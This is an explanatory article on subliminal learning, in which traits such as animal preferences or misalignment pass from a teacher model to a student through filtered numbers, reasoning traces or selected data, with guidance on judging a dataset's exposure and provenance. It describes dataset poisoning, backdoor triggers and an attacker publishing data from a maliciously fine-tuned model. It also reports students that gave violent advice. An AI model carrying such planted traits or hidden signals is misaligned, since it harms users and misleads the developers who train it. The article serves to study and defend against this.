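# Trusting public training datasets that may carry hidden signals from AI models

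## What hidden model signals in data are and how they were shown to exist

A hidden signal is a statistical pattern in training data that changes the dispositions of a model trained on it, even though the content does not express those dispositions. Language models leave such patterns in the text they generate. A second model trained on that text can acquire a lasting trait of the first, such as a liking for owls, a habit of flattering users or a tendency to give harmful advice. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning. In the best-known experiments, the text contained only numbers.

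People who use public datasets usually judge them by reading samples or by running a filter that removes objectionable content. Both methods rely on what the text means, so they can miss a hidden signal, which has no meaning that a reader could find.

### How one model's output becomes another's training data

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining trains the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Here, a "base model" is any trained network that further training starts from, so a finished chat model such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano is a base for anyone who fine-tunes it. Two models share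 a base if developers made both from the same base model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, which changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

The text for any of these stages can come from another model. The model that generates the text is called the teacher, the model trained on it is the student, and training the student to imitate the teacher is called distillation. One reason to use generated text is that collecting human text is expensive, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes. The supply of usable web text has also levelled off, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which describes synthetic text as now a standard component of training. That paper introduces FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens of web text rephrased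 by a small open model, SmolLM2 1.7B. Another team rephrased two trillion tokens for an earlier dataset, Nemotron-CC.

Open fine-tuning datasets depend on teacher models at least as heavily. The data-graphics site Voronoi looked at 27 widely used datasets released from 2023 to 2025. Its *Open models' training data* (2026) estimates that Chinese models, led by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, generated 98% of the 2025 data. The estimate is rough because it counts rows, and a row may be a short instruction or a long piece of reasoning. Some of the datasets do not name their teacher.

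Model-written text also enters datasets unintentionally, through web crawls. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector over 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. The detector makes mistakes, but probably too few to explain the figure, since it flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021. The firm Graphite found that around half of new online articles since early 2025 were AI-written, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite sampled only articles and listicles, which may be why its number is higher. Both studies drew their pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training data.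 Anyone who trains on a recent crawl is therefore training partly on text from unknown models given unknown instructions.

### The owl experiment

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) examined what a student model picks up from such data besides its content. *Nature* published an extended version in April 2026.

In their main experiment, the team gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt that told it to love owls, then asked this "teacher" model to continue sequences of numbers, a task unrelated to birds. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the procedure with other models and gave examples of the wording, such as the system prompt "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" and a request to extend "378, 232, 489, 550" by a few more three-digit numbers. The original team then filtered the teacher's answers, keeping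 only those with between one and ten whole numbers from 0 to 999, according to *Subliminal Learning*, Graphcore Research's summary of the original paper. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on these answers without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many different phrasings.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time. The study compared this rate with those of GPT-4.1 nano before any fine-tuning and of a student fine-tuned on a matched control dataset, which GPT-4.1 nano generated using the same prompts and procedure but with no system prompt to give it the trait. The control matters because fine-tuning on number lists might by itself have changed which animals a model names. Press accounts disagree about which comparison produced the published figure of 12%. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals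 in data* (2026) gives it as the rate for the student of a neutral teacher, while ECOticias' *AI models can secretly pass hidden traits to other models* (2026) gives it as the rate before training. The conclusion is the same either way, since Graphcore Research report that the effect "cannot be explained by finetuning on arbitrary number sequences". Similar shifts appeared across ten animals and trees, each averaged over three training runs, and also when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

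Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the filter had missed meaningful references to the trait. Cloud and colleagues had looked for such references by asking language models to classify the data by trait, placing examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training on them, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers could not tell trait-linked ones from others better than chance. A failed search is weak evidence that nothing is there, and the experiments with mismatched models described below provide stronger evidence against Hickok's suggestion.

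Independent groups have reproduced the effect in models whose weights are public. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset, and for several animals that had shown no effect in the original tests on Qwen. They did not find it in Llama 3.1. Their students learned through LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on top:

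W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here r, the rank, is the smaller dimension of B and A, and α sets the size of the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The preference for an animal transferred at some ranks but not others, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders do not know whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA in the same way.

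### Misalignment through numbers and reasoning

A preference for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful or malicious answers. They made it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which was already known to cause bad behaviour far beyond programming. The teacher again generated only numbers. This time the filter also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, in case the teacher favoured them and a student learned malice from them.

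According to ECOticias, an environmental news site that reported on the *Nature* paper, the student gave misaligned answers to eight neutral prompts almost 10% of the time, while the original GPT-4.1 gave none and control students stayed below 1%. The site also reported that the student gave 2% more false answers than the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Some of the misaligned answers were extreme. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from a student's reply to a user who complained about a husband, and it quotes another reply that recommended eliminating humanity to end suffering. Because about nine in ten answers showed nothing wrong, a developer who tried a handful of prompts could easily have missed the change.

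The version with reasoning traces is closer to what developers do. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the written working by which a model gets to an answer. The misaligned teacher produced traces for mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only those that reached the correct answer and contained no sign of misalignment. They report that students fine-tuned on these traces became misaligned, while control models trained on traces from aligned teachers did not. Brodsky also describes this result in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. Correct worked solutions are among the most sought-after kinds of training data, and most of the open datasets from 2025 that Voronoi counted contain reasoning by a handful of teachers.

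The traits in these experiments are simple, a limitation acknowledged in the *Nature* paper. How more complicated traits would be transmitted is an open question.

### What happens when teacher and student have different bases

The effect depends on the teacher and student having matching base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not to a student built on Qwen2.5. Most pairings of different GPT models also failed. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a network's weights). The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states the condition slightly more loosely than the 2025 version, requiring "the same (or behaviourally matched) base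 models".

This failure limits the danger, and it also suggests that the pattern affects only networks closely related to the one that produced it. If the owl numbers had contained allusions to owls that the filter missed, a capable model from another company should have been able to learn from them too, but Qwen2.5 learned nothing reliable from the numbers. This result is the best answer to Hickok's objection, though an incomplete one, because two related models might share associations that no other model has.

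### The shared-base theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the shared base. The argument for squared error is short.

Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights θ. Training gives the teacher its trait by adding a small update t to its weights, while the student remains at θ. For any input x, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on x with respect to its weights, evaluated at θ. Multiplying a small change in the weights by J gives the approximate change in the outputs, so the teacher's output on x differs from the student's by about Jt.

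Now the student takes one step of gradient descent on half the squared distance between its output and the teacher's. The gradient of that error is Jᵀ (J-transpose) times the student's output minus the teacher's, which comes to −JᵀJt. Gradient descent moves against the gradient by a learning rate η, so the student's update s is

s = η JᵀJ t

The inner product of the two updates measures whether they point the same way:

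t · s = η tᵀJᵀJ t = η ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's. It points at least partly in the same direction unless Jt is zero, meaning that the trait left the outputs on x unchanged. The argument doesn't require x to have any connection with the trait, so x can be a number sequence. With many inputs, the inner products add up.

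The result applies to the teacher's objective as well as its weights. If the teacher's step t was a gradient step that lowered some loss, the student's step s also lowers that loss, to a first approximation, even though the student never trained on it. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reach the same conclusion by tracing how the update changes the student's predictions.

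J appears twice because both models start from the same base. A student that starts from a different base has a different Jacobian, K. The trait then contributes η tᵀKᵀJt to the inner product, which is no longer a square and so can be positive or negative. The difference between the two bases also adds a term unrelated to the trait. If the two networks also differ in architecture, their weights do not correspond and the comparison is meaningless.

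The theorem covers only one small training step. Real training takes thousands of steps, J changes along the way, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps also point towards the teacher. It fixes the sign of the inner product but barely constrains its size, so the student's step may be almost perpendicular to the teacher's. Moving towards the teacher's weights also doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, shifted teachers' internal activations in various directions, some random, and trained students on the output. The students always took on the shift, but a recognisable trait appeared only when the direction had a meaning for the model. They also found that plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, failed to pass traits between language models, whereas the adaptive optimisers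 developers normally use succeeded.

The theorem also does not directly cover the owl experiment. The owl teacher got its trait from a system prompt, so its weights were identical to the student's and t was zero. The theorem applies only if the prompt acts much like a small change of weights, which is plausible but an additional assumption. It explains why such a transfer is possible, but it could not have been used to predict the 60% result.

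### The handwritten-digit experiment

The effect also appears without language, in a network small enough to train in minutes. Cloud and colleagues used MNIST, a standard task in which a classifier sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. They gave the classifier a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning, trained a student on those outputs alone, and found that the student could classify digits.

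In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary. The teacher trains on real digits using only the ten digit outputs, but its auxiliary outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did. It learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of pure noise, without training on any digits, labels or the teacher's digit outputs. The students averaged 55% correct on real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

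To match the auxiliary outputs, the student has to adjust its hidden layers, and these adjustments resemble those the teacher made when it learned to recognise digits. The student's digit outputs are computed from these improved layers, even though the outputs themselves were never trained.

Kitkana and Arora used the same network to test what happens over many steps, which the theorem leaves open. On about 78% of steps, the student's update pointed in a direction that improved digit recognition. The alignment was very slight, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between the two directions, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. When they removed that small component from each update in which it appeared, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. In this network, the entire effect came from a very slight alignment that persisted throughout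 training. The experiment cannot show that the same holds in a large language model.

Starting from identical weights may not be necessary either. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the *Nature* paper, *Subliminal Learning*, the published version adds digit experiments in which a trait passes between networks with different initial weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that identical initial weights are sufficient for a single step but not that they are necessary.

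### Three things a dataset may carry

People who worry about a dataset's safety may mean any of three problems, each of which needs a different kind of check.

Overtly bad content is material whose harm is visible to a reader. One example is the insecure-code dataset used to train the misaligned teacher. A competent programmer who read through it would notice the security holes. Training a model to behave badly in one task also has a surprising effect, which is to encourage misaligned answers in other tasks, according to a Nature Asia (2026) release on work by Betley, Warncke and colleagues.

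Someone plants a trigger by poisoning a dataset, which means deliberately altering it to change the models trained on it. The aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. For example, in a poisoned dataset of customer-service answers, every question containing a certain odd phrase might receive a reply that gives away account details. A model trained on it behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. Such a trigger is hard to find by sampling, because a few hundred bad examples can be mixed in with millions of good ones. But in this ordinary form, the model has to learn the link between cue and behaviour from examples that contain both, so a reader who saw every example would come across them.

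Even that reader would miss a hidden signal. Each line in the owl dataset is an acceptable answer to a request for numbers, and a teacher model without the owl prompt could have produced any one of them. The dataset differs from what the base model would have generated without that prompt in how often particular numbers follow others. To notice this, a reader would need both sets of outputs. Even then, an unusual surplus of some number would not point to owls, because the link between the surplus and the trait lies in the base model's weights.

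Hidden signals also differ from planted triggers because they can arise by accident. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the nonprofit FAR.AI who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Live Science how an attacker could use them deliberately. The attacker would fine-tune a model towards a malicious goal, have it generate data that others will find useful, and publish that data for anyone who trains the same base model. Hollinsworth considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. An accident would only require developers to release a dataset that looked clean but came from a teacher model with a flaw they had not noticed.

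## Judging whether a dataset could affect a given model

The same data can change one model and leave another untouched. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A copy trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal in 87% of answers. A copy trained by updating all the weights did so in 3%. Before using a dataset, a developer therefore has to judge exposure, meaning how likely any hidden signal in the data is to change the model they plan to train, given how they plan to train it.

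Suppose a small company wants to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, better at school mathematics. It plans to fine-tune the model with LoRA on a public dataset of 50,000 worked solutions. The dataset's page credits "a Qwen model" without giving the version, and the publisher kept only solutions with correct final answers. The company's risk depends on whether the two Qwen models share a base, how it runs the training, whether it trains and deploys the model with the same prompt format, how varied the problems are, and how much of the dataset came from a teacher model with an unwanted trait.

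### Whether the two models share a base

Whether the model shares a base with the one that generated the data matters more than anything else the company can check. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer across different bases, but larger experiments since then have found a little. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tried to increase transfer by using each student's own probabilities to select the examples that most strongly carried the trait. Transfer between different models was still much weaker than between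 copies of the same model.

Hidden signals pass between model families more easily in ordinary prose than in numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing on a positive view of Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin through normal-looking text. Some of this transfer probably comes from meaning in the text that the filters missed. In a similar dataset about Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one row in 200. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different model as judge, students named Catholicism about half as often at the lowest LoRA rank. A student with a different base model from the teacher's is therefore well protected against signals in numbers, but less so against a faint slant in prose.

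The company's two models may not share a base even though both are called Qwen. The name covers models of several sizes and generations, and networks of different sizes have no corresponding weights. Two versions made from one checkpoint do share a base, and there is some evidence that traits can pass between them. Blank and colleagues looked at two members of the OLMo-3-7B family, one tuned for chat and one for written reasoning. They extracted the internal shift that a trait produces in each model and found that it helped to predict the other's trait-laden number sequences. OLMo's shifts made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. The result is only suggestive, because they measured prediction and did not train a student. Still, if the solutions came from another fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the company should assume that traits can pass.

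### How the developer trains, and the LoRA objection

Nief and colleagues gave the most sceptical reading of subliminal learning, calling it a LoRA artifact in their paper's title. In their experiments, the effect rose and then fell as they increased the adapter's rank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins never transferred. If they were right, a developer who used full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, would not need to worry about subliminal learning.

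Feng and colleagues traced the rise and fall to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but with their scaling of LoRA, lower-rank adapters need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased to 256.

Full fine-tuning needed more data. With 10,000 sequences, adapters of rank 32 and above barely picked up the preference for cats. With 500,000, adapters of every rank tested picked it up, and so did fully fine-tuned models. A fully fine-tuned student reached 86% for owls after a million sequences. Repeating data was less effective than adding unique sequences. At high ranks, forty passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800. With enough unique data, plain gradient descent also passed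 on the preference, which Blank and colleagues had not managed.

Feng and colleagues found that regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage a model from moving far from its starting point, can cause side effects rather than block them. A rank-128 student learned nothing about cats from 10,000 sequences, but it named them in 78% of answers when its training included a penalty on large weights. They suggest that a simple preference is a simple change to the model, and that regularisation favours simple changes over memorising the data.

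LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect. But the numbers above are closer to a worst case than to an average, because Feng and colleagues reported each setting at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate as a developer would, by lowest error on held-out sequences, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences mostly did not. Whether a preference transfers can thus depend on a learning rate that was chosen without considering hidden signals.

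A failed transfer in one laboratory does not prove that a model is immune. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) used 30,000 sequences per animal and its own settings, and its Llama 3.1 8B students named the target animal almost every time.

### Whether training and use share a prompt format

The other half of the sceptical case has held up better. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using three system prompts: Qwen's default, which begins "You are Qwen", the same text with ChatGPT's name and maker substituted, and an empty prompt. They then asked each student for its favourite animal under all three prompts. The table shows the share of answers that named the wolf, at LoRA rank 8.

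| System prompt in training | Asked with Qwen prompt | Asked with empty prompt | Asked with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

Comparing students within a column is more informative than comparing figures across a row, because the prompt alone changes how often a model mentions wolves. In each column, the student trained with that column's prompt has the highest figure, and the other two students have similar figures. Using a different prompt from the one in training removed most or all of the effect.

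Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends largely on how the student processes particular parts of its input. They recovered most of the effect by switching the LoRA adapter on only while the student processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt. When they switched it on everywhere except that word, little of the effect remained. When the system prompt was empty, the markers that separate the turns of a chat played the same role. Students trained without any chat format showed no effect.

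Feng and colleagues do not contradict this, since they trained and tested under the same default prompt. But it gives developers little reassurance, because most people train a model in the format in which they will use it, as the mathematics company will. Anyone who relies on a mismatch also relies on every later user keeping it. A student that seems to lack the trait under one prompt may still show it under another.

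### How varied the prompts are and how much of the data is affected

There is little direct evidence on prompt variety. In the closest study, Feng and colleagues found that new sequences have more effect than repeated ones, but they added new prompts and new answers together, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters. All their prompts also asked for numbers. 50,000 different problems would probably expose the company more than 500 problems with a hundred solutions each.

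The type of task offers less protection than one might hope. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, gave seven new tasks to a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher with a favourite animal and found that students acquired the preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested a case very close to the company's, using solutions to GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training on the solutions shifted the student's preferences among 30 animals, most strongly towards animals related to the teacher's favourite.

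Mixing in clean data weakens the signal. Feng and colleagues took answers to ordinary instructions from a teacher model with a preference for Ronald Reagan and replaced a growing share of them with clean answers. The student's preference for Reagan weakened at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning, and at the smallest shares of the teacher's answers it was no stronger than the untrained model's. They ran this experiment once, on a dataset where some of the signal may come from faint traces of meaning in the answers, so the result does not give a safe percentage for other data. Dilution helps someone who mixes many sources, but not the company, because its 50,000 solutions all have the same author.

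### Four accounts of what carries the signal

Researchers disagree about how training on number sequences can give a model a preference for owls. The disagreement matters for judging whether a dataset could affect a model because each explanation points to different data and traits to worry about.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, call unrelated tokens entangled when raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. This happens because a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens but represents them in a space of only thousands of dimensions, so it cannot adjust each token's probability independently. For example, raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087". A teacher model with a preference for owls then writes "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learns to do the same becomes slightly more likely to say "owl".

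Zur and colleagues tested entanglement without any training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B "You love the number 23", the share of answers naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals, while the original training experiments had worked for 7. Entanglement does not seem to be the whole explanation, because data would then be safe if the teacher avoided improbable tokens. When they prevented a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from using tokens with a probability below 5%, success for owls fell sharply, from 60% to about 28%, but almost half of the effect remained unexplained.

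In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues instead locate the signal in divergence tokens, the few positions at which teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. Blank and colleagues report that transfer survived when Schrodi's team trained only on tokens that were not entangled. Leaving out the divergence tokens eliminated the effect, according to Nief and colleagues. On this account, exposure grows with the number of separate positions where a trait could change the teacher's next token. That would explain why unique examples matter more than repeated ones. It would also make the working in a mathematics solution riskier than the final answer, since a correct answer leaves the teacher no choice of what to write.

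Divergence tokens show where the signal is but don't explain how the student turns it into a preference. Blank and colleagues study this with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal activations. They measured the average shift that a system prompt about cats caused in the teacher, and the average shift that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers caused in the student. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, while a student of a neutral teacher showed almost no such alignment.

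Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, with the cat prompt still in place, prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its acquired preference. So the vector accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

This account predicts that a student will acquire only traits that a steering vector can produce in its base model. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the strength of steering correlated with the strength of transfer at 0.75, and preferences for four animals with no steering effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer. However, Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model, using a rank-1 adapter and a higher learning rate. The prediction may therefore hold for one training setup and fail for another, so a developer who used such a list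 to rule out traits could miss some that do transfer.

Hadley and Gultepe ask why a model links an animal to particular numbers. It could have learned the link from human text, such as cats and their nine lives, or the link could be an accident of its weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken learned associations but create more accidental ones. Over ten random seeds, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. The result favours accidental links, although the noise might also have made the students easier to shift in general. If the links are accidental, only a model closely related to the teacher will share them, and shuffling the numbers should destroy the signal, as Cloud and colleagues had found.

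The last two accounts disagree on whether students of a prompted teacher imitate a steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found that they did not, while Blank and colleagues found that they did. The two teams used different vectors, which may explain the different results. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", and Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the trait prompt itself.

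Zhao and Zhong compared several of these ideas, and their results favour steering vectors over entanglement. In each of twelve experiments, they gave 30 Qwen2.5 teachers one trait each from a single category, such as colours, and measured how each teacher changed its student's liking for all 30. They then checked which measure best predicted the resulting 900 effects. Measures based on entangled tokens had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44 with the effects, while steering the untrained student by adding the teacher's activation shift gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.81.

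Their table is also hard to explain if the link is purely accidental. A teacher that loved emerald raised the student's liking for green more than its liking for emerald, and traits with related meanings generally moved together. In three quarters of the cases they examined, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did.

The accounts are partly compatible, since one concerns positions in the text, another how the student model changes, and another the origin of the link. They all explain why a shared base model matters, but developers cannot yet use any of them to rule out the transfer of a particular trait.

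### Selection alone can carry a trait

In the cases so far, the signal came from a teacher model that wrote the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can also pick up a trait from how examples are selected from existing data. The paper used preference data, in which each item is a pair of answers with one marked as better.

Their explanation rests on an approximate regularity in language models, which they call log-linearity. Take a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r. The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the response is roughly an inner product of two vectors:

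log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

The vector ψ depends only on the training example, and φ only on the system prompt. Each has about 10,000 entries. A behaviour that a system prompt can produce, such as answering in Spanish, corresponds to a direction in this space, so every example's ψ points slightly towards or away from it, even if the text has nothing to do with Spanish.

In an ordinary dataset these small leanings mostly cancel. Suppose each of 50,000 examples leans by 0.01 in a random direction, one way or the other. Their sum will typically be about 0.01 × √50,000, or 2.2. If they all lean the same way, the sum is 500. Nobody reading the examples would notice the difference, because each one still leans by only 0.01.

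Liu and colleagues measured this build-up in number sequences. They found only weak correlations (0.05 to 0.27) between how strongly a single example favoured the trait and the effect of training on that example for one step. When they sorted the examples into groups and trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85.

In the experiments of Aden-Ali and colleagues, a student trained on selected pairs containing no Spanish began to answer in Spanish. Other selections made students favor an animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The effects crossed between model families, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that they carry over to different student models. This is plausibly because models from different companies judge real answers in partly similar ways, though they invent numbers in very different ways.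 A selected dataset can therefore affect a developer's model even if that model does not share the teacher's base.

Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on ordinary sets of questions and answers, which tend to be less diverse than preference data. Training settings also matter. Feng and colleagues found that student models barely acquired a liking for owls when training only weakly penalised them for departing from the original model, but did acquire it when the penalty was stronger. According to MIT lecture notes on this work, such data seems to amplify tendencies a model already has rather than teach it entirely new ones.

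Preference labels can also carry hidden signals. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes a modest effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the original labels raised the model's preference for a target animal relative to a control model, and training on swapped labels lowered it.

### Random numbers that no teacher wrote

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They took about 20,000 prompts asking for more numbers and filled in the replies with a random number generator. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on all of these left its favourite animals roughly unchanged. They then estimated, for each number in the replies, whether learning it would push the model towards or away from naming the elephant. They trained a fresh copy on the same text but left some numbers out of the loss, the measure of error that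 training reduces, so the model read those numbers but did not learn to produce them.

The untrained model named the elephant in 17% of answers. Leaving out the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised this to 80%, averaged over five runs, while leaving out a random 27% changed almost nothing. Leaving out the numbers that favoured elephants brought the rate close to zero. The rate for cats rose from 2% to 54%, but snakes and orangutans, which the untrained model rarely named, reached only 6 to 8%. This fits the idea that the filtering amplifies tendencies the model already has.

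The effect seems to come from many small biases, consistent with log-linearity, rather than from a few decisive numbers. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated influence and left out one tenth at a time, the elephant rate changed steadily from one end of the ranking to the other.

The method is a weak way to attack someone else's model. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of one model with a different random seed or data order. When Long and Paulo made their estimates on the untrained model, the only one an outsider would have, the elephant rate rose only to between 25 and 28%. An attacker would also need the victim's training code to skip the right numbers. But the experiment shows that data no model wrote can still have a hidden effect, because the choice of which parts to learn from can itself carry information.

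### Pretraining

Most experiments on hidden signals have studied fine-tuning, so developers have little evidence about pretraining. A model that starts from fresh random weights does not share a base with any teacher, so Cloud and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect it to pick up a teacher's traits. A web crawl also mixes the output of many models under many instructions, so their signals should partly mask one another.

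Other findings are less reassuring. Pretraining updates all the weights, but Feng and colleagues found that this protects a model only when unique data is scarce, which it never is in pretraining. Developers also use models to choose which web pages to keep, and the effect has passed between model families through data selection. None of this shows that the effect occurs at pretraining scale, because a million number sequences from one teacher model are a poor guide to trillions of tokens from many sources.

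Continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a large general corpus, is closer to the experiments. If a developer trained SmolLM2 1.7B further on FinePhrase, which is web text rephrased by that same model, the teacher and student would share a base, and the dataset would provide a very large amount of unique text from a single teacher. A new model trained from scratch on FinePhrase would not share the teacher's base.

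### Three datasets compared

The mathematics company is highly exposed if the solutions came from a relative of Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues found that low-rank adapters picked up a preference from 10,000 examples, and the company has 50,000, all from one model and in the chat format its product will use. If a Qwen model of another size or generation wrote the solutions, the exposure is much lower, but not zero, because there are traces of transfer between Qwen and Llama. The most useful thing for the company to find out is exactly which model version wrote the solutions.

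High exposure means that a trait would probably pass to the student if the teacher had one that the student lacks. It does not mean that harm is likely, because the teacher may have no such trait. An unmodified copy of the student, working without a special system prompt, has none. The danger comes from earlier fine-tuning of the teacher or from instructions it was given, and the dataset's page gives no information about either.

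Suppose that the company instead used an archive of answers that people posted to a mathematics forum before 2020. No chat model wrote them, so there is no teacher model that could pass on its traits or share a base with the company's model. The archive may contain errors and rudeness, but a reader can find those. The risk of hidden signals is close to zero if the company uses the whole archive. It rises somewhat if a third party used a language model to pick the "best" answers, because the model's choices could carry a signal.

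An anonymous set of preference pairs is the hardest of the three to judge safe. The answers may come from people, models or both, and an unknown person or model chose the pairs and marked the preferred answers. Switching to a student model from another family would largely protect the company against hidden signals in the mathematics solutions, but it doesn't offer that protection here. Reading the pairs doesn't help either, since each one can be genuine and sensible. Without knowing how the pairs were selected and labelled, the company cannot put an upper limit on its exposure.

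## Checking a dataset's record of origin

The mathematics company knows only that "a Qwen model" wrote the 50,000 solutions in its dataset and that the publisher kept only those with correct final answers. It lacks most of the facts that determine its exposure to hidden signals. Those facts belong to the dataset's provenance, the record of who or what wrote, selected and altered the data, and when. Looking for them takes less work than running experiments, since it may only require reading a paper and writing to the publisher. The company also has to check that the files it downloads match the record.

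### What a useful record contains

People usually document datasets for other reasons, such as copyright, privacy or bias in whom the data represents. Someone worried about hidden signals most needs to know the exact version of the model that generated the text. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so for an open model, the record should identify the exact weight files. It should also list the base model and any later fine-tuning, because a model's name doesn't reliably indicate what it was built from, as the transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o showed.

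The system prompt matters just as much. In the owl experiment, the teacher and the model that generated the matched control data differed only in their system prompts, so a record that omitted the prompt would have been identical for the two datasets.

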